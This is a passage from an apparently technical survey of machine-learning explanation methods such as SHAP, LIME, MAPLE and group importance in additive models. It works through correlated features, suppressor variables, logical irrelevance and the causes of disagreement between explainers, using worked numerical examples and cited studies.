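MAPLE's slopes are approximate because a straight-line fit can't capture the squared term, which tilts the fit slightly in a direction that depends on the neighbors. With 20 equally weighted neighbors, the standard error of each slope would be roughly 0.16.

### When training picks the feature

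So far the model has been fixed, but when two features carry almost the same information, training can produce a model that relies on either one, and a faithful explainer will show whichever the model uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, study this in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. They suspect that the feature chosen first in a correlated group gains an advantage that later trees reinforce.

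The simulated data had 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The target was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. For each level of correlation within the groups, the whole process was repeated 50 times with new data, and the features were ranked each time by their average absolute marginal SHAP value. Stability is the average rank correlation between the repetitions.

| Procedure | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
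|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One very large model, about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average over 30 models with different random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

DASH, Caraker and colleagues' own procedure, trains 200 models with varied settings, keeps the accurate ones, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. Averaging over models that differ only in random seed works about as well here, which supports the view that the benefit comes from averaging over independently trained models.

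The evidence for the first-mover mechanism is weaker. The very large model is already the least stable at a correlation of 0, where no features compete, and its instability there is more than half of its instability at 0.95. It also predicts worse than the others, so overfitting could be part of the cause. In a more direct experiment, importance within a group became steadily more concentrated as the number of trees increased in a single model, but not in an average of independent models. The paper derives the first-mover advantage by assuming that the target depends on only one of two features. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that simple linear boosting would alternate between the features if the target depended equally on both, as in the main experiment, and they attribute the concentration in that case to how trees split the data.

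On real data, the instability can be much worse. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. When only the random seeds changed, the stability of the best tuned model was 0.376, compared with 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. On California house prices, where correlations are milder, the best tuned model reached 0.969.

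Caraker and colleagues also report accuracy but warn against reading it as correctness. They define the true importance of a feature as an equal share of its group's weight. If a model uses one feature of a group and ignores another, an explanation that reflects this is legitimate but loses points on this measure. Explanations score higher when they divide importance evenly within a group, which DASH encourages by design.

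Sharing importance evenly between correlated features can give credit to a feature that doesn't affect the target. In a further test, the target depended on one feature, and a second feature was only correlated with it, at 0.9. The second feature received 6.8% of the importance in the best tuned model and 8.9% under DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH's figure rose to 17.3%. This need not be an error by SHAP, since the individual models may use the second feature. But an average over many models describes none of them exactly, so a bank can't use it to tell a rejected applicant what its model did. Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH for auditing a model's explanations, not for replacing the model.

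Conditional SHAP makes the attributions for such models more similar, but the feature rankings still disagree. With a correlation of 0.8 and an input of $a = b = 1$, it attributes 0.6 to $a$ and 0.4 to $b$ for the model $F = a$, and the reverse for $F = b$. The gap between the two features is one minus the correlation, so it shrinks as the correlation rises.

### Groups of features

Reporting one number for a group of correlated features avoids much of this trouble. In the example, both versions of SHAP give $a$ and $b$ a total of 1, whichever one the model uses. More generally, if the groups are independent of each other and the model is a sum of one part per group, marginal and conditional SHAP give each group the same total, which is the group's part of the output minus its average.

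Real groups seldom meet these conditions. Aas and colleagues explained a model of mortgage defaults with 28 features, which they sorted into 12 groups by rank correlation. For one customer, the twelfth group raised the probability of default more than any other group under the conditional estimate, but lowered it the most under Kernel SHAP. Some correlation remained between the groups, and boosted trees can contain interactions across them, so summing within groups did not make the two definitions agree.

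Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, read group importance directly from an additive model. For a group $G$ and $N$ training rows, they add up the group's contributions for each row and average the absolute totals:

$$I_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{ij})\Bigr|.$$

The importance of the pair is 0.80 in both models, $F = a$ and $F = b$, although the individual importances are 0.80 and 0 in one and 0 and 0.80 in the other.

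Their experiments use explainable boosting machines, a kind of GAM designed to split the signal of highly correlated features evenly. When they duplicated a feature, the model assigned half of the effect to each copy, and the pair's importance was twice that of either copy. Even splitting makes training less arbitrary, but a strong signal can disappear from a ranking of single features if enough columns share it.

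Contributions can cancel within a group as well. When the label depended on whether $x$ was larger than $z$, and the two were highly correlated, the pair's importance was lower than that of either feature alone. The total is correct, but it does not show that the two features have large effects of opposite sign, so a user needs to see the individual curves too.

Bosschieter and colleagues applied the measure to predicting depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents. Life events and trauma were the most important group, although only five of the group's features were among the top 20. In a study of 105,336 hip-replacement patients, a group of features describing the patient's community was about eight times as important as race for predicting death within 90 days. Any single community feature may still not outweigh race, because eight features that were each as important as race would together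 reach that figure if their contributions always rose and fell together.

A group's importance also doesn't measure how well a model could predict without it. In the depression study, a model trained on the top three groups predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine, even though the other six had substantial importance in the full model. Correlated groups can substitute for one another, as correlated features can.

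## Experiments with irrelevant features

A feature can be irrelevant to the model, to the target or to one particular prediction. The model doesn't use the first kind. It does use the second kind, called suppressors. The third kind, logically irrelevant features, may appear in the model's formula, but they belong to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A non-zero score from an explainer is unfaithful if the model doesn't use the feature, but it can be faithful for the other two kinds, so a test's outcome depends on which kind of irrelevant feature it includes.

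### Features the model does not use

In theory, most explainers give an unused feature a score of zero.

| Explainer | Score in theory | Source of non-zero scores in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, centered | 0 | Leaving the curve uncentered |
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | Sampling only some subsets of features |
| Conditional SHAP | 0 only if the feature is independent of the others | Correlation, which is part of the definition |
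| LIME | 0 | Random samples |
| MAPLE | 0 if the model is linear and MAPLE keeps every used feature | Curved effects, dropped features |

LIME's sampling noise appears whenever a linear function doesn't fit the model perfectly. For example, if $F = a^2$ with an unused feature $u$, and LIME draws 5,000 normal samples around $a = 2$ with a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient of $a$ is about 4. The curvature that the linear fit misses acts as noise, which gives the coefficient of $u$ a standard error of $\sqrt{2/5000} = 0.02$. Among 100 unused features, the largest coefficient would typically be about 0.05, enough to outrank a used feature with a slope of 0.03. For a linear model, the fit is perfect, and without a penalty the coefficient of $u$ is exactly zero.

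Kernel SHAP has a similar problem when features interact. For $F = ab$ at $a = b = 1$, with missing features set to 0, the SHAP values of $a$, $b$ and the irrelevant feature $u$ are ½, ½ and 0. If the regression leaves out the subsets $\{a,u\}$ and $\{b,u\}$, it returns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Leaving out subsets is unnecessary with three features but unavoidable with hundreds.

Penalties in the regression can make an explanation more or less accurate. Suppose that $F = a$ and that $a$ and $u$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in the rows used for the fit. A ridge penalty, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients, shifts some of the effect of $a$ to $u$. With a weight of 0.1 relative to the average squared error, it produces coefficients of 0.81 for $a$ and 0.14 for $u$. A lasso penalty, which penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients, gives $u$ a coefficient of exactly zero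 here, but it can also remove a feature with a weak real effect. LIME samples each feature independently, so the ridge problem mainly affects explainers that fit to real rows.

Feature selection can add noise to an explanation. If a user asks LIME for ten features and the model uses three, the other seven places go to unused features with small accidental coefficients. An uncentered partial dependence curve can be more misleading. For the model $10 + 2a$, where $a$ averages 0, the partial dependence on an unused feature $u$ is a flat line at height 10, so someone who reads heights as contributions would conclude that $u$ contributes 10.

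Adding a random column to a dataset doesn't guarantee an unused feature, because the model may learn to use it. An ordinary linear regression on 1,000 rows, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the target, would typically give a random column, also with standard deviation 1, a weight of about 0.03. An explainer that reports this weight is faithful to the model, which has overfit. The 2,000 formulas that Carmichael and Scheirer used avoid this problem, because a written formula uses only the features that appear in it.

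### Unused features in a benchmark

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) built a library of datasets that contain features with no effect on the label. Each dataset has five features, 1,000 training rows and 100 test rows. In the linear version, the features have weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the nonlinear version, the label is the sum of a sine, an absolute value, a square and an exponential, and the fifth feature has no effect. In the version made of step functions, two features have no effect.

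Liu and colleagues tested five levels of correlation between features, trained several kinds of model, and compared LIME, MAPLE, SHAP, SHAPR and other explainers against random scores. They did not vary the number of uninformative features or report those features' scores separately, so their results don't show how often an explainer assigns importance to one.

Two of their five measures also set different standards for an unused feature. One compares an explainer's scores with the change in output when each feature alone is unknown. For an unused feature this change is exactly zero. Another uses conditional SHAP values as the truth, and these can be far from zero. Suppose that the model is exactly the linear formula, every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, and all five features equal 1:

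| Weight in the model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 2.64 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 1.36 |

The unused feature gets 1.36 under the second definition, almost as much as the feature with weight 1. Liu and colleagues warn that conditional values can spread importance to features the model doesn't use, and offer the marginal definition as an option. But they measure agreement with an ordinary correlation, which doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores. The two rows of SHAP values have a correlation of exactly 1, so at this input the benchmark would give the maximum score both to an explainer that assigns the unused feature 0 and to one that assigns it 1.36. A direct test would report the unused feature's score in the units of the model's output.

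The datasets can still make such a test realistic. Liu and colleagues made a synthetic version of a real dataset of 4,898 wines, then compared explanations of models trained on each. The mean squared difference was between 0.009 and 0.052 for SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, compared with about 2 for random scores.

### Suppressors

A suppressor is harder to judge because the model does use it. In the earlier example, the target is a signal $s$ and the features are $a = s + n$ and $b = n$, where $n$ is noise. The best model is $a - b$. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while baseline blood pressure depends on age. A model that uses age to adjust for the baseline predicts the disease better, so age is a suppressor.

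Suppose $s$ and $n$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the features are $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, and the model's output is 1.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, centered | 3 | −2 | Contribution |
| Marginal SHAP | 3 | −2 | Contribution |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25 | −0.25 | Contribution |
| LIME without bins | 1 | −1 | Slope |
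| Pattern | 1 | 0 | Covariance with the output |

Conditional SHAP credits $b$ because $b$ is informative once $a$ is known, even though $b$ alone carries no information about the signal. If only $b$ is known, the expected output is 0, the same as with no features. If only $a$ is known, it is 1.5, because half the variation in $a$ is signal. Adding $b$ then corrects it to 1, a change of −0.5. The attribution to $b$ is −0.25, the average of 0 and −0.5 over the two orders in which the features can be added.

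MAPLE would return the slopes 1 and −1 if it kept both features. But, as with the product $3ab$, splitting on the suppressor $b$ leaves the average output the same on both sides, so MAPLE may drop it. That would misattribute the model's output, although it would look like a success to someone interested in the target rather than the model.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the scores for a more general version. Their target is −1 or 1, the first feature is the target plus noise, and the second is noise alone. If the noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

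$$w_2 = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,w_1.$$

Partial dependence, LIME and both versions of SHAP all assign importance to the second feature, the suppressor, unless $c = 0$, when the model doesn't use it and its scores are correctly zero. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude it.

Pattern, which scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives the suppressor a score of zero. Plots of the average output among inputs that share a feature value also give it zero effect. Shapley values can too, depending on the value function $v$. When $v$ measures how much of the target's variance a subset of features explains, the suppressor's Shapley value is zero if one trained model supplies the weights for every subset, but nonzero if a separate model is trained for each subset.

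### An image test that the model's own weights fail

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested the same idea earlier on images of 8 by 8 pixels in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, a distracting pattern appeared in the upper left and upper right, and random noise covered the whole image. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left.

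They trained logistic regressions, which were nearly always right at the highest signal strength, and measured how well each explainer ranked the signal pixels above the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME leveled off at about 0.6, and a version of SHAP that accounts for correlation did moderately well. Pattern and a related method based on conditional averages approached 1. In a harder version, where the signal appeared only in the corner it shared with the distractor, the tendency to highlight suppressors got worse.

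The model's weights also highlighted the upper right corner. The model is a logistic regression, so its weights describe it completely, and an explainer could reproduce them exactly and still be penalized. The experiment is good evidence that LIME and SHAP don't pick out the pixels associated with the class. It is much weaker evidence about whether they recover the model's effects, because the ground truth comes from the data.

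Haufe and colleagues cite later benchmarks that extend this approach to nonlinear image tasks, brain scans with artificial lesions, and text balanced by gender. They also cite PatternGAM, which adapts Pattern to additive models, and PatternLocal, which adapts it to individual predictions. All of these define importance by association with the target.

### Is crediting a suppressor an error?

Haufe and colleagues think the underlying problem is that researchers design explainers without first defining a correct explanation. LIME's inventors, for example, never specified which features it should highlight, so importance was defined as whatever the algorithm computed. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it against theory and known answers.

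They propose a formal criterion called the statistical association property. An explainer has this property if a non-zero score for a feature implies that the feature is statistically associated with the target. They argue that the common uses of explanations require this property. A doctor who sees age near the top of an explanation may conclude that age is a risk factor, or may reject a good model because age is known not to matter. A high score for a protected attribute such as sex may mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence from another feature, which is nearly the opposite of what an auditor would suspect.

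These are real misreadings, but a suppressor's score does describe the model. An explainer that gave $b$ a contribution of zero would be wrong about $a - b$. If the sensor that measures $b$ breaks and reports 0 instead of 2, the output at $a = 3$ jumps from 1 to 3. An engineer needs to know this, and the marginal SHAP value of −2 for $b$ predicts it correctly.

Both sides accept much of this. Haufe and colleagues write that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that influence on the output is useful for debugging. They object that changing $b$ alone creates a situation that would not normally occur. If the noise rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the output of $a - b$ stays the same. This makes "using a feature" ambiguous as a claim about the world, but the formula still contains $b$.

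The association property is also too strict as a general test of importance. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let the target be $ab$. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Under the property, neither feature could be called important, so even a perfect model would have no important features. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems may need another definition when the information is in the combination of features.

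Estimating a suppressor's score more accurately would not make it evidence that the suppressor is related to the target. Even with the exact curves of a GAM, one can't tell which features are related to the target without knowing how the features are correlated.

### Logical irrelevance

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) challenge SHAP in a different way, using logic to explain predictions. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, they look for sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, however the other features change. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set.

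The simplest of their group's examples appears in a later overview by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model has two features, each 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

At the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. But if all four inputs are equally likely, SHAP gives $x_1$ a value of 0 and $x_2$ a value of 0.25.

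SHAP gives $x_1$ a value of 0 because its changes to the output cancel across the two orders in which the features can be fixed. The average output is 0.75. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ first raises it to 1, a change of 0.25. Fixing $x_2 = 1$ first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing $x_1 = 1$ lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The changes for $x_2$ are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The main effects are 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, and SHAP splits their interaction of −0.5 equally between them.

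Marques-Silva and Huang give the example of a decision tree with four binary features. It outputs 1 only if $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0, and the only minimal set of features whose values guarantee that output is $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. Yet SHAP assigns 0.1719 to $x_1$ and −0.1198 to each of the others, which gives the irrelevant feature the largest absolute value.

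They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. The first column below gives their percentages, which count a function if the problem occurs at one or more of its 16 inputs. The second column gives their counts divided by the total number of inputs.

| Problem | Functions affected | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 75% |
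| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.90% | 0.2% |

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already reported the first three problems, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no features. The Shapley values are exact, so estimation error does not cause these problems.

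### What SHAP gets right in these examples

The decision tree does use the logically irrelevant feature $x_1$, since it can never output 1 when $x_1$ is 1. According to Marques-Silva and Huang's table, fixing $x_1$ at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and SHAP's positive value reflects this. The logical analysis identifies what guarantees the output at this input, while SHAP measures how the feature values move the output away from its average. Both results are correct, and they conflict because the two methods define relevance differently.

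Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate part of this reply, namely that $x_1$ has the opposite sign from the other features, so SHAP marks it as pushing against the prediction. They answer that irrelevant features also outrank relevant ones of the same sign in 11.65% of the functions. This refutes an argument based only on signs, but the explanation in terms of averages doesn't depend on the signs differing.

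*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers two more criticisms, that other definitions of Shapley values exist and that the examples are small classifiers. The definition matters in at least one case. Létoffé and colleagues describe a classifier with three features and classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. It predicts class 1 exactly when the first feature is 1, yet SHAP gives the three features 0, 0.083 and −0.5. Those values come from averaging the class numbers as if they were quantities. If SHAP explained whether the prediction is class 1, it would give the first feature 0.5 and the other two zero, in agreement with the logical analysis. This change wouldn't fix the problem for the decision tree, whose classes are already 0 and 1.

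In a purely additive regression model, an irrelevant feature cannot outrank a relevant one. If $f_j$ is not constant, changing feature $j$ alone can change the output, so the feature is logically relevant. Only unused features are irrelevant, and marginal SHAP gives them zero. A relevant feature can also get zero when its effect equals its average. The misranking requires features to interact, and they can interact in an additive classifier if the explainer is applied to its final yes-or-no decision.

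### The corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues blame SHAP's results on its value function, which they replace while keeping Shapley's rule. The new function sets $v(S) = 1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) introduces this kind of value function and finds that the scores no longer depend on the numbers assigned to classes. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares it to the functions game theorists use for voting, where a coalition either wins or loses.

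The corrected scores are zero exactly for the logically irrelevant features. They are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the two-feature example, and 0 for $x_1$ and ⅓ for each of the other features in the decision tree. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) builds scores directly from the minimal sets. One of its scores, the Deegan–Packel index, divides the credit equally within each minimal set and averages over the sets, which gives the same four values for the tree.

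The corrected scores measure contributions poorly even on the simplest models. In an additive model, the only set of features that guarantees the exact output contains every used feature, so each of $k$ used features gets a score of $1/k$. For $2a + b^2$ at $a = 1$, $b = 2$, the scores are ½ and ½, while the centered contributions are 2 and 3. For $0.001a + b^2$, the scores are still ½ and ½.

Létoffé and colleagues tolerate small changes in the output, which can help. If $a$ lies between −1 and 1, the term $0.001a$ can change the output by at most 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.01, $a$ becomes irrelevant and $b$ gets the full score of 1. But the user has to choose the tolerance, and so determines which features count as irrelevant.

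## Surveys and comparisons of explainers that disagree

Practitioners rarely have the model's formula to check an explainer against, so many run several explainers on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one explainer, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement between explanations.

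The interviewees expected different explainers to lead to consistent conclusions, but not to give matching numbers. All but one thought that the values can't be compared directly. Most looked at the top five to ten features, and they saw a disagreement when explainers picked different features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

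### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one explainer ranks income first, debt second and age third, with a negative sign for age only. Another ranks debt first, income second and age third, all with positive signs. The table compares the two on each measure. Its last column gives the average score for two random explanations of seven features, where the first four measures count only the top five features.

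| Measure | What it counts | Example | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features in common | 1 | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | Top features in common with the same sign | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and sign | 0 | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 | 0.50 |
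| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking | 0.5 | 0 |

They applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based explainers: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input), Gradient × Input (the gradient times the feature's value) and Integrated Gradients. The data were COMPAS criminal records (seven features), German loan applications (20 features), news articles and photographs. For the two tabular datasets, they trained logistic regressions, neural networks, random forests and boosted trees.

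On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for several inputs. Sampling noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations converged, and computed SHAP from all 128 subsets of the seven features. The explainers scored higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures, but random explanations would too.

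The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but neither explainer in one pair agreed with either explainer in the other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure something closer to contributions. The split appeared on every measure and for both kinds of model that have gradients, including logistic regression, whose log-odds contain no interactions. Explainers can therefore disagree strongly just because they measure different quantities.

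On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same image segments, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Both methods switch segments off and record the change in the model's output, so they measure similar things. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers.

Explainers disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so explainers are more likely to make different errors. But complexity can also increase disagreement between correct explanations, because explainers can divide interaction effects among the features differently.

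### How people choose an explanation

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions. Participants saw at least some disagreement in 96% of cases, though the researchers had picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement. Asked which explanation they would rely on, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7%.

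Their reasons had little to do with the model. A third of the reasons cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% cited a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Another 32% said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, which is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model does something unexpected. One participant noted that Gradient × Input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race. Anyone who rejects an explanation for that reason may be rejecting a faithful account of a biased model.

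The paper reports that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. This is 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and the other two used a measure such as fidelity. The result is good evidence that the problem puzzles some practitioners, but it is a poor estimate of how many.

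### An explainer that disagrees with itself

The same explainer can also give different explanations when it is run twice on the same input. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) introduces LEAF, a testing tool that runs an explainer 50 times on each input. For each pair of runs, LEAF divides the number of top features that appear in both by the number that appear in either, then averages the results over all pairs. If two lists of four features differ in one place, they share three of five features and score 0.6.

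Amparore and colleagues tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on 100 inputs from each of four datasets, with six kinds of classifier. On the dataset with 10 features, SHAP returned the same features every time, while LIME was highly stable only for linear and logistic models. On the datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP became unstable too, because the software's default settings cover every subset of features only when there are 11 or fewer, and sample subsets when there are more. Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

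Because the model, input and settings are the same in every run, these differences come entirely from estimation error, but the score can exaggerate them. If the fourth and fifth features have values of 0.051 and 0.050, a tiny change swaps them and lowers the score to 0.6, although the explanation is practically the same. The score also doesn't reflect changes in sign or order among the features that stay on the list.

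In a larger comparison, *A quantitative approach for the comparison of additive local explanation methods*, Doumard, Aligon and colleagues (2023) used six measures on 304 public datasets. They also found that LIME and SHAP lack precision for individual predictions, though both handle many features efficiently and give intelligible overall summaries. Coalitional methods, which examine selected groups of features together, gave better local explanations but took much longer when there were many features. Doumard and colleagues recommend choosing a method by the number of features and the user's purpose.

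### Disagreement from interactions and dependence

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement between explainers to the choices that define an explanation. Building on the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues, they first fix the type of explanation, so that an explanation of a single prediction isn't compared with one of the whole dataset, or a single feature's score with a group's. That leaves two choices. The first is whether to fill in missing features from the marginal distribution, the conditional distribution or a single reference input. The second is whether to leave interactions out of a feature's score, share them among the features involved, or count them in full for each.

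Their example is

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4.$$

$X_1$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. $X_4$ depends on $X_3$: it is normally distributed around the value of $X_3$ with variance 1. The other features are independent. At $X_1 = X_2 = X_3 = 1$ and $X_4 = 2$, the output is 8, and the average output is 0. The two choices give six different explanations of this prediction:

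| Filling in | Interactions | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Left out (centered partial dependence) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Marginal | Shared (marginal SHAP) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Marginal | Counted in full | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Conditional | Left out | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.96 |
| Conditional | Shared (conditional SHAP) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 3.48 |
| Conditional | Counted in full | 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 2 |

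The disagreement about $X_1$ and $X_2$ comes from their product, and that about $X_3$ and $X_4$ comes from their dependence, which means that knowing one changes what to expect of the other. None of the numbers contains estimation error.

Herbinger and colleagues prove three theorems about such differences:

- If two explanations fill in missing features in the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that include it. Without interactions, they agree.
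- If the features are independent, the average squared difference between leaving interactions out and counting them in full, added over all features, equals the corresponding difference in the variance credited to the features. For $3X_1X_2$ alone, both are 18, because each feature gets either none of the variance of 9 or all of it.
- If two explanations treat interactions in the same way, the difference between the conditional and marginal versions depends only on how much the two ways of filling in change the average outputs. If the features are independent, they change nothing.

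The first theorem refers to interactions in the value function, which can exist even when the formula has none. $X_3$ and $X_4$ enter the formula separately, but under conditional filling they share information, which creates an interaction of −2.96 between them at this input. The last three rows of the table therefore disagree about both features. Herbinger and colleagues list the same conditional value for $X_4$ whether interactions are left out or counted in full, but by their own definition the full effect is $2X_4 - 2X_3$, or 2 here. Dependence between features can thus cause disagreement about interactions as well as about filling in.

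### Regions where explainers agree

If interactions and dependence between features cause disagreement, one remedy is to divide the data into regions where both are weak and explain each region separately. Laberge and colleagues (2024) did this for interactions with FD-Trees, which Herbinger and colleagues describe as aligning partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance. GRANITE generalizes FD-Trees to dependence and to groups of features. Both methods grow a decision tree. At each step, GRANITE tests many two-way splits of the data, recomputes the explanations within each part, and keeps the split that most reduces disagreement.

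In the example, splitting on $X_2$ and $X_3$ is enough to make all six explanations agree. Where both features equal 1, the model is $3X_1 + 1 + 2X_4$, and its two remaining features are independent. All six explanations there give 3, 0, 0 and 2 for $X_1$ through $X_4$.

The explainers agree partly because their scores are now measured against the average output in the region. That average is 3, not 0, so the scores add up to 5 instead of 8. $X_2$ and $X_3$ get zero because they don't vary within the region, although the model uses both. The agreed scores are misleading unless readers treat the description of the region as part of the explanation.

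Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals. Splitting the data by whether the day was a working day separated a rush-hour pattern from an afternoon pattern. A single partial dependence curve had averaged the two together. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on test data for boosted trees. Three levels of splits allow up to eight regions.

| Source and type of explanation | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
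|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, individual predictions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions, permutation importance | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Dependence, individual curves | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Dependence, permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Results for neural networks and random forests were similar. Features vary less within small regions, so splitting reduces disagreement even when it reveals no simple structure. For the smooth product $3ab$ with independent normal features, successive splits on $b$ leave about 36%, 12% and 4% of the disagreement, close to the figures in the first row. The rush-hour plots are therefore better evidence of useful regions than the percentages. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read.

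### Other causes of disagreement

GRANITE defines disagreement as a difference caused by how explainers fill in missing feature values or how they treat interactions, so its conclusion that these are the only two sources is partly true by definition. Practitioners compare explainers that also differ in other ways.

The most important difference is whether an explainer returns slopes or contributions. Suppose a credit score is $2a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and average 0, and $b$ is the length of an applicant's credit history in years, measured from the average. For an applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = -3$, the slopes are 2 and 1, but the contributions are 2 and −3. The explanations disagree about the sign of $b$'s effect and about which feature matters more, even though both are exact and there is no interaction or dependence between the features. The short history lowered this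 applicant's score by 3, and one more year would raise it by 1. The conflicting signs for bankruptcy in the interview could have a similar cause.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the sign of an attribution, as the choice of background data did for the model that sums its four features. GRANITE includes a single reference input as one way to fill in features, but its theorem about filling in compares only the marginal and conditional versions. Two explainers that both use marginal filling can still use different background data.

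The scale of the output also matters. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, warn that SHAP's software for trees uses probabilities for classifiers from a popular library, so its values don't add up to the log-odds a user may expect. Converting probabilities to log-odds can also cause problems, because some tree models output exactly 0 or 1. The log-odds would then be infinite, so the user has to impose a limit. On one dataset, 60% of predictions reached the limit, and the limit dominated the results.

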